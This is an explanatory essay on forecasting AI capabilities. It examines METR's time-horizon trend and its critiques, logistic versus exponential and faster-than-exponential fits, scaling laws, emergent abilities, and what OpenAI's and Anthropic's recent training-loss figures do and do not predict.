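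Longer tasks are also often harder to score. METR's earlier tasks have clear success criteria that a program can check. For the November update, Kinniment and colleagues also asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers had to judge those tests themselves. A system's score in hours then depends on an estimate of how long a person would need and, for some tasks, on a researcher's opinion of whether the system succeeded.

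### Errors in the human times

METR treats the time humans take on each task as exact, although the figure often comes from a few people or from an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with that uncertainty included. This widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14% but changed the doubling times by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

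Failed human attempts made more difference. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a programmer who gives up after ten hours doesn't affect the average, and the task looks shorter than it is. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

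Horizons can change this much while the doubling time hardly changes because the trend is a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, log₂ of every horizon rises by 1, so the line moves up but keeps the same slope. The trend then reaches month-long and year-long tasks one doubling time earlier. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which moves either date by about four months at the fastest rate and eight at the slowest. Counting the failed attempts brings both dates forward by one or two months at the fastest rate.

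A forecaster who only wants a date can tolerate a large error in the horizons, provided it is about the same for short tasks as for long ones. ErnestScribbler suggests that it might not be, because stronger programmers may have attempted the harder tasks, but could not test this without more data from METR. If stronger programmers did attempt them, the measured times for long tasks are too short relative to those for easy ones, and growth is faster than the plot suggests. The horizon doubled 7.5 times between GPT-4's four minutes and Opus 4.6's 12 hours. If typical programmers needed twice as long as METR's for the longest tasks, but the same time for the shortest, it would have doubled 8.5 times, and the doubling time would fall from 131 days to 116.

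The small change in the doubling times supports the past trend. It is weaker evidence about tasks that take a month or a year, because nearly all the timings come from tasks that take less than a day.

### Does ten times longer mean equally harder?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. The statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a spline, a flexible curve of smoothly joined pieces, and fitted it to the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. The curve could not slope downwards, but the data determined how much harder longer tasks were.

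The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes was barely harder for AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both steps have the same height on METR's plot.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curve on groups of tasks left out of the fit. It predicted the results better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. They also found that repeated attempts at a task give less information than METR's formula implies. If the runs were independent, a system would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks. The actual figure was 83%, so six attempts at one task give far less information than single attempts at six different tasks.

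Most of the improvement was for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest systems, so the reanalysis gives little reason to revise the horizon estimate for Opus 4.6.

Forecasts depend on whether the nearly straight relationship between task length and difficulty continues beyond the longest task in the data, which takes about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should. The curve might go flat again or become steep. Suppose that somewhere between 12 hours and a work-year of 2,000 hours there is another flat stretch as wide as the one from 2 to 30 minutes, a factor of 15. AI systems would get through 3.9 of the 7.4 doublings to a work-year in almost no time. At 3.6 months per doubling, the wait would fall from 2.2 years to about one. If the stretch were instead twice as steep as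 the rest of the curve, the wait would rise to 3.4 years. Ability would grow at the same steady pace in both cases. A flat or steep stretch just above 30 hours would also affect the forecast for the nearer target of month-long tasks.

Their method also gives each system an ability score, much like the ECI, that does not depend on converting difficulty into hours. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's plot, the scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than the corrected horizons were. The steady trend may therefore be in ability on this set of tasks, with hours as a convenient label for it. If so, extending the line forecasts ability, and converting that forecast into months or years of work requires a separate assumption.

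The time a task takes humans may also be a poor measure of its difficulty for AI in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks. The relationship is strong overall on the software tasks, which is why the plot works as well as it does.

### Long tasks that consist of short ones

A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR counts work as a single long task only if it is coherent and hard to split up, such as debugging a complicated system where every fix reveals a new problem.

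Cotra doubts that much year-long work is hard to divide among people. Debugging one failing test takes an hour, and splitting it up wouldn't help. A simple browser game takes a day, and its parts depend on each other so closely that one person will probably build it fastest. But a team can divide a month-long software project, and nearly always divides one that takes several years of labour. A mathematician's year of work on a single conjecture may be an exception.

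If long projects are only collections of shorter ones, AI systems might complete them well before their horizon reaches 2,000 hours. In the extreme case that Cotra describes, systems that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some dividing up the work and others doing it. If "consistently" means 80% of the time and β is again 0.6, this would require a 50% horizon of about 400 hours. That is 3.3 doublings above the 40 hours of November 2026, or about a year at 3.6 months per doubling.

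Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. People on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and it might take two months just to split a six-month project into parts that people can do without that understanding. It could still work for many software projects, since AI systems are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. By that measure, a 2,000-hour project that is easy to divide might count as a few weeks, while the mathematician's conjecture might still count as a year.

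## Can the data tell steady growth from a slowdown or a speed-up?

The dates for month-long and year-long tasks assume that the time horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate. Past data can only partly test this, because a logistic curve looks much like an exponential at first.

Suppose two quantities start at 1 and at first double every period. One grows exponentially, while the other follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and equals 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−t)) after *t* periods.

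| Periods | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 34 |

The exponential and logistic curves differ by about 3% after 5 periods and by a factor of about 34 after 15. Around period 10, the logistic curve reaches its inflection point, at half its ceiling, and its gains start to shrink. Its value there is still half that of the exponential. The upper end of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate, so we could not tell from one model's time horizon whether growth had passed such a point. Several models in a row would be better evidence, because the doubling time at the inflection point is twice what it was at the start.

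The ceiling is even harder to estimate. After 5 periods, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10,000 would be at 31.9, compared with 31.0 for a ceiling of 1,000. An error of 3% in the last measurement could therefore change the estimated ceiling tenfold.

METR did not fit a logistic curve to its time horizons, and says it has seen no sign of growth slowing. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had data on only 12 frontier models. An exponential with two parameters already accounted for at least 96% of the variation, so METR expected a more flexible curve to fit noise. It also considered the date of any plateau "essentially impossible to predict". These are good reasons not to estimate a ceiling from the data, but they aren't evidence that there is no ceiling.

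### A forecast of a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the fit implies a ceiling of a little over three hours.

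They also proposed a model in which progress has two components:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" means what a model can do without writing out intermediate steps, and "reasoning" means the quality of those steps. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted constants. Because the components multiply, improvements in reasoning can keep the horizon growing after the base has levelled off. In the fit, the base curve has its inflection at 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve at 6 June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

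Ge and colleagues' explanation is that progress in base models had levelled off because of the cost of ever larger models and datasets, and that reasoning then drove further gains. New technologies tend to improve fastest soon after they appear, and developers had been training models to reason for little more than a year. On this account, growth would stop without another breakthrough of similar size. Ge and colleagues offered this as a plausible alternative, not a refutation of METR. *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, has a firmer title, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially".

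The logistic curve fitted the 15 horizons much better than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, while this comparison measures errors in the horizons themselves. A four-minute miss therefore counts the same whether the horizon is four minutes (a 100% error) or 160 minutes (a 2.5% error), so the latest few models largely determine the result. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curves on the same data used to fit them.

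Later models soon passed the implied ceiling of three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15, had a horizon of about five hours, and METR had published that estimate seven weeks before the paper's date of 9 February 2026. On 20 February, METR added Opus 4.6, whose horizon is now estimated at about 12 hours. By November the horizon was about 40 hours. Even METR's old trend was too low, since Cotra calculated that it implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

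It is a little early to reject the two-component forecast, because it predicted a plateau only after July 2026. So far there is no sign of a plateau on tasks that a program can check. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update found growth on these tasks was still exponential. The forecast's premise about base models also looks doubtful, because the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall faster in February 2026.

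### The trend break in 2024

The same data could instead mean that growth has sped up. METR's original paper noted that horizons seemed to double about every three months among models from 2024 alone, but there were too few of them to rule out chance. Over such short periods, the estimated doubling time depends heavily on the starting model. On METR's original tasks, GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of 9.2 minutes, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of 29 minutes, which gives a doubling time of 98 days. Starting from the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which had a horizon of 8.6 minutes, gives 200 days, close to the long-run doubling time.

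In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a more careful test using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index of results on WeirdML V2. It fitted eight shapes to each: a single straight line, a line with at most one break, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and five curves that bend upwards, the steepest of which reaches infinity at a finite date.

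A curve with more parameters will usually fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the shapes by their predictions. It fitted each shape to the earlier models, measured its error on models from the next six months, then added one more model to the fit and repeated. It also checked whether leaving out a single model would change which shape predicted best.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. None of the eight shapes levels off towards a ceiling, so the test compared steady growth with faster growth and could not show whether a plateau would predict better. Its six-month predictions are also weak evidence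 of which shape would predict best over five years.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best, perhaps because of the unusual test conditions described earlier. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works well, so the speed-up may be smaller elsewhere.

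The cause is less certain than the break itself. Developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written-out reasoning within a few months of each other, so their effects cannot be separated in the data. The timing also does not quite fit reasoning models as the cause. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI dates the faster trend to early 2024, while OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, that September.

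Part of the break in time horizons may come from the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, since the leading models' horizons passed through that range in 2024. But the flat stretch cannot explain the growth that followed, which was all above 30 minutes. Between February and November 2025, the best horizon rose from about one hour to about five, doubling roughly every four months.

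### A single jump or a steeper slope

When a new model scores well above the trend, progress may have sped up, or it may have jumped once and returned to its old pace. Suppose an index has been rising by 14 points a year. A single jump of 10 points followed by the old pace gives a gain of about 20 points after nine months, and so does a pace 1.9 times as fast with no jump. After three years, the gain is 52 points with the single jump and 80 points with the faster pace.

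This problem arose in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Todd considered four explanations. The result might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training computation that it could not repeat. AI systems might have learned general skills that carry over to ever longer tasks, or they might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd thought the first two most likely, and suggested watching whether the next one or two large releases were also above the trend.

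By November there was more evidence for a steeper slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities had advanced about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The interval runs from about 1.3 to 3, so the speed-up could be slight or as large as the one in 2024. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos with no later change of pace, but thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Forecasters outside the company had to wait for that evidence.

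### The case for ever faster doublings

Some forecasters expect the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. In Todd's summary of the usual argument, an AI system needs general skills, such as planning and correcting its own mistakes, to complete tasks that take several weeks. Once it has those skills, it should also be able to complete tasks that take several months. The step from one month to two would then require less new ability than the step from one hour to two.

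Even a slight shortening of the doubling time has large effects in the long run. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Any number of doublings then fits within 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years. Yet the early part of the curve is hard to tell from steady growth. The first five doublings take 16.4 months, and a steady doubling every four months would produce 4.1 doublings in that time. The two horizons differ by less than a factor of two, which is within the error of METR's estimates for recent models.

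Moss's reanalysis of METR's data shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of curve. The table gives the average forecast date for a 50% success rate under each of four curves of how ability rises over time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, associates the 125-year threshold with automated coding.

| Shape of the ability curve | Tasks of one month | Tasks of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
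| Straight line (steady doubling) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

These dates for month-long tasks are later than those in the previous section, presumably because Moss counts a month as about 730 calendar hours, while METR counts it as about 160 working hours. The quadratic curve brings month-long tasks forward by ten months and 125-year tasks by 31 months. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* also describes an attempt to fit a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from what Moss had assumed before looking at the data. A commenter with access to METR's analysis objected that the faster curves would fit less well if Moss included models back to 2019. Moss then added those models, and the four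 curves still fitted about equally well, though none fitted a kink in the trend well.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, relied on a trend that keeps speeding up. By 2027, the scenario's AI systems could complete tasks that take people years. In *tdko's shortform*, a series of forum posts, tdko compared the scenario's trend line with GPT-5, which had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. The line reached about four hours at the end of that year, so the horizon would have had to double about every six and a half weeks to catch up. According to Todd, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about one hour in February 2026, so the line was too high by a factor of at least four.

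In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found a much larger gap between the scenario and work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the scenario's horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's. But real research work is messier than METR's tasks, so the gap reflects both an error about the shape of the curve and the difference between tests and real work.

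The missed dates count against the scenario's particular curve more than against the argument behind it. If the skills needed for weeks of work are enough for months of work, difficulty should stop rising with task length somewhere above a week. Nguyen and Fithian found no such flattening among METR's longer tasks, but the longest of those takes about 30 hours. A commenter on Todd's essay raises a better objection, which is that junior software developers who can complete tasks of several weeks are not immediately as good as senior developers at guiding a project for months or years. Long projects seem to require additional skills, such as judging early which design will still work a year later. AI systems might acquire those skills quickly too, but the argument depends on their needing few new ones.

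### A chain of S-curves

A long exponential trend can be made of many short S-curves. Each new method improves quickly and then levels off, and another takes over. Ge and colleagues see METR's trend this way, so they treat extrapolating it as an implicit forecast that breakthroughs will keep coming.

They also prove a theorem about several S-curves that are multiplied together and level off one after another. With four equally steep curves, the logarithm of the product at first grows four times as fast as that of a single curve. Each time a curve levels off, the growth rate drops, to three times that of a single curve, then two, then one, and finally zero. On a logarithmic axis, the line therefore bends downwards at every step. METR's line bent upwards in 2024, so a fixed set of methods that all start together cannot explain it. New methods have to start later, as reasoning does in the formula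 with two components.

Suppose each new method eventually multiplies the horizon by 16 (four doublings) and then yields no further gains. A new method every 16 months would keep the average doubling time at four months. Starting from 40 hours, a method that had just come into use could take the horizon to 640 hours, well past a working month. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would require another method. If that method came a year late, the forecast date for a one-year horizon would be a year too early, even though the forecast for a one-month horizon would be unaffected.

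On this view, the past trend also contains less evidence than it appears to. Ge and colleagues had 15 models, but they explain them with only two methods, which is very little data for estimating how often new methods arrive. A five-year extrapolation depends mostly on that estimate. Assuming that no more methods will arrive is not a cautious default either. The simple logistic fit relied on that assumption within months of a large advance, and the assumption was wrong.

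The pace at which new methods appear could change if AI does more of the research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes exponential growth while humans do the research, faster-than-exponential growth as AI takes over, and exponential growth again once research runs at machine speed. Ability then levels off. A simple curve could fit any one of these phases well and still fail to predict when the next one starts.

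## Does falling training loss predict what models will be able to do?

The curves in the last section track test results over time but not their causes. For training loss, researchers have formulas that predict it from its causes, chiefly the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. OpenAI used one to predict a model's loss from runs that used a ten-thousandth of the computation. Predicting what a model with a given loss will be able to do is much harder.

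### The formula for loss

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this scaling law to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values), and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A/N^α is the part of the loss that comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the part that comes from limited text. The first shrinks as N grows and the second shrinks as D grows, at rates that α and β determine. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be certain how a sentence that begins "She named the dog" will continue.

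The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. In the table, both N and D increase tenfold with each row. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so computation grows a hundredfold each time.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Computation (Chinchilla = 1) | Loss | Loss above E |
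|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 0.06 |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 1,000,000 | 1.72 | 0.03 |

Each hundredfold increase in computation halves the loss above E, so the gains shrink predictably. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had already found similar regularities in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude.

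E is uncertain because no model's loss has come close enough to it for anyone to measure it directly. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered DeepMind's data from a chart, fitted the formula again, and got 1.82 for E and larger values for α and β. The losses the two fits predict differ by 0.04 for Chinchilla and by 0.11 for a model trained with a million times as much computation. The second difference is more than three times the 0.03 of reducible loss that the larger model would have left under the original fit.

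The constants also depend on the training text and the design of the model, and both have improved. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined publicly known model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public training texts from each year. By 2025, better text improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in computation would have, and better designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The gains were mostly independent, so together they were equivalent to about 44 times the computation. Researchers call computation adjusted for such gains effective compute.

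Patel and Han ran their experiments with at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ associated with the largest models. They suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well. They could not compare their models by loss, because a model's loss on a test text depends partly on how closely that text resembles its training text, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. The same problem affects any comparison of loss between different companies' models.

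### Why loss falls smoothly

Loss is an average over a very large number of predictions, so no single ability affects it much. Suppose a model suddenly learns to balance chemical equations, and this lowers its loss by 2 on one token in 10,000. The average falls by 0.0002, which is too small to notice on a chart.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds on this idea with a theory that a model learns many separate skills, each abruptly, starting with those most often needed to predict its training text. If the usefulness of these skills falls off in the right way from common to rare, they combine to produce a smooth curve like the one in the formula. Other theories explain the same curve differently. But if this one is even roughly right, the averaging that makes loss predictable also removes most of the information about any particular skill.

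OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 show the difference. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a simpler formula, loss = aC^b + c, where C is training computation and c corresponds to E. It fitted this formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, then predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the main run began, without using any results from that run. The prediction was very close to the actual loss.

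To predict an ability, OpenAI had to extrapolate less far and choose its measure carefully. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to predict GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The measure was the average logarithm of the success rate, on which a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 10% to 100%. Most of the predictions were good, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, which would be the most useful ones for forecasting new abilities.

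OpenAI also reported that the trend changed direction on one task, "hindsight neglect", in which a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible, regardless of its outcome. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many tasks that small models could not do at all and larger ones could. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, while the 13-billion-parameter version scored much higher. Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

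Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often creates the apparent jumps in ability. Suppose an answer has five digits, and a model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. As that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the chance that the whole answer is right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many characters were wrong, the improvement became gradual. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, occurred under two scoring rules, one of which gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. They produced jumps in image-recognition models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

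Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, defended a version of the original claim. They noted that some smaller models do well on supposedly emergent tasks, which suggests that size is the wrong thing to plot scores against. When they plotted scores against loss, models with the same loss did about equally well whatever their size, provided that they had the same training text and design. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until loss fell below a threshold, and then improved. This happened even when the scoring gave partial credit.

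Some jumps come from the scoring and others probably do not, but a jump that comes from the scoring can matter just as much for forecasting, because a lot of real work is also all-or-nothing. If a proof has 1,000 steps and a system gets each step right 99% of the time, with no chance to correct itself, it will almost never finish a correct proof. At 99.9% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.99% it succeeds 90% of the time. The improvement per step is smooth, but a mathematician who wants a finished proof sees a sudden change. To predict that change, a forecaster has to measure the success rate per step and know how many steps the task needs.

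### From small runs to task scores

Developers want to forecast a model's abilities before they pay for a large training run. A common approach is to predict the model's loss on the correct answers to a test, then convert that loss into a percentage score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, using small models that took 1% of the computation of the two larger models whose scores they wanted to predict. Their predictions were within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tests, but were off by an average of 6.9 points on four others.

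Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from loss because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40%. It chooses correctly if the three wrong options get 20% each, but wrongly if one of them gets 45%. The loss on the correct answer is the same either way. Errors also add up when forecasters predict the loss first and then use it to predict the score, since any mistake about the loss carries over.

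A 2025 analysis by Lourie and colleagues found that only a minority of scaling laws for task scores extrapolate reliably. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) cite this finding in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* and look for a better predictor than loss. Their method shows a model an expert's written solution and measures how well the model predicts each token, weighting important tokens more heavily, such as rare words or points where the model is uncertain. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the earlier ones.

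Patel and colleagues tested the method on 18 reasoning models and six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Loss on ordinary web text had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with the models' scores, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The best combinations of the new measures reached 0.81, even on benchmarks that had not been used to choose the combination. The new measures also roughly halved the error in predicting scores later in a training run, after up to 18 times as much computation.

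These results help a developer plan the next model, but they don't extend very far. At the pace since 2017, training computation grows 18-fold in about a year and a half, and about 15,000-fold in five years. The method also needs a written solution to learn from, so it can't be applied directly to problems nobody has solved.

### How long a model can pass for a human writer

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to get from loss to ability without any benchmark. Their *Direct Approach* starts from L − E, the loss above the irreducible term. In theory, this is the average amount of evidence that each token of a human text gives a perfect judge that a person wrote it and the model did not. The evidence adds up as the judge reads. A judge who starts undecided and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of 9 to 1, which takes ln 9, or about 2.2, units of evidence:

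tokens needed = 2.2 / (L − E)

For Chinchilla, L − E is about 0.25, so a perfect judge would need nine tokens. Human judges need far more, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply this number by a factor. If the factor is 50, a person would need about 445 tokens, or some 330 words. As loss falls, judges need a longer passage. Barnett and Besiroglu reason that if people can't distinguish a model's text from real scientific papers, even over the full length of a paper, the model could do much of the work of a scientist. They treat the computation such a model would take as an upper limit, since developers may find ways to reach the same ability with less computation.

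The estimate depends heavily on the constants in the formula. For a 13,000-token paper and the same factor of 50, L − E must fall to about 0.0085. If N and D grow equally, this requires about eight billion times Chinchilla's computation under DeepMind's original constants, but about 13 million times under the constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later fitted to the recovered data. The estimates differ by a factor of about 600, though both sets of constants come from the same experiments.

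The method provides little information about ability above the human level, because the best possible result is to be indistinguishable from human writers. The scale ends when L reaches E, where the passage needed to tell the model from a human becomes infinitely long. It therefore can't distinguish a system that writes like a competent biologist from one that could outperform every biologist.

A very low loss might still require abilities that no writer has. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. A scientist writing a paper only has to copy down the result of an experiment, whereas a model has to predict the result from the pages before it. This is a good reason not to treat human ability as a limit on what pretraining can produce, but it can't be used to calculate how far above that level a model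 with a particular loss would be.

People are also surprisingly bad at predicting the next token. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language Models are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) that even a small version of GPT-3 did better than the people they tested. AI passed humans on this measure years before it could do most of their work, so the point at which a model's loss matches a person's has no special meaning for a forecaster.

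### OpenAI's loss from 2022 to 2026

What loss measures became a practical question in November 2026, when Pachocki proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards and published OpenAI's own figures as a start. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

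The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain left out an unreleased model that OpenAI's chart included. Their two slopes differ by a factor of 7.1. That factor could be from about four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish technology news report.

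The small yearly falls in loss, 0.022 before February 2026 and 0.156 after, add up over a text. If the figures are natural logarithms per token, as in the definition of loss given earlier, a fall of 0.022 makes a typical 100-token passage about nine times as probable under the model, and a fall of 0.156 makes it about six million times as probable.

The scaling law alone does not predict a faster fall, because the formula gives smaller and smaller gains if computation grows at a constant rate. Unless the measurement is wrong, something else must have changed at OpenAI, such as how quickly it added computation, its training text or its methods.

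The break looks even sharper in individual models. Mowshowitz points out in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also had similar losses. Loss began to improve steadily only with GPT-5.3. Yet GPT-5, released before GPT-5.2, scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

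Even with the full chart, it is hard to say what a future loss value would mean for a model's capabilities. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would go with which loss.

### A measurement artefact?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. The test text is OpenAI's own code, and recent models train more heavily on code. Their loss on code could fall quickly while their predictions of other text improved much less.

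In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of the pretrained versions of 19 open-weight reasoning models on web pages, code and a mixture of other texts, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of results were strongly correlated, and the choice between them hardly affected Ivanov's conclusions. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't refute it, because OpenAI could have shifted its training towards code more abruptly than the developers of these models did. Only OpenAI's loss on other texts would show whether that happened.

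How a model splits text into tokens can also distort the comparison. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.60, and another splits it into 200 longer tokens with an average loss of 0.75. Both total 150, so the models predict the passage equally well, but the second looks worse. OpenAI switched to a new set of tokens with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that its figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer on average, the missing correction would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the years before 2026 look too flat. It would not explain why loss fell so fast from 2026 on, because those models were released long after the switch.

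Mowshowitz doubts that the whole pattern is an artefact but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI says it had only a small amount of test text. OpenAI could check this most simply by measuring the same 13 models on a larger and more varied set of text.

### Delayed progress at OpenAI

The faster fall could be real and still be a poor guide to the future, because it may reflect OpenAI catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described its model Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the date of the break. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and the pretraining of GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually put the largest training runs at three or four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its problems,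 apply the accumulated research and scale up again. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but thinks other explanations should have to do better.

Anthropic's figures give this account some support. Kaplan published the company's loss curve on 4 December 2026, in response to Pachocki. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test texts, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable.

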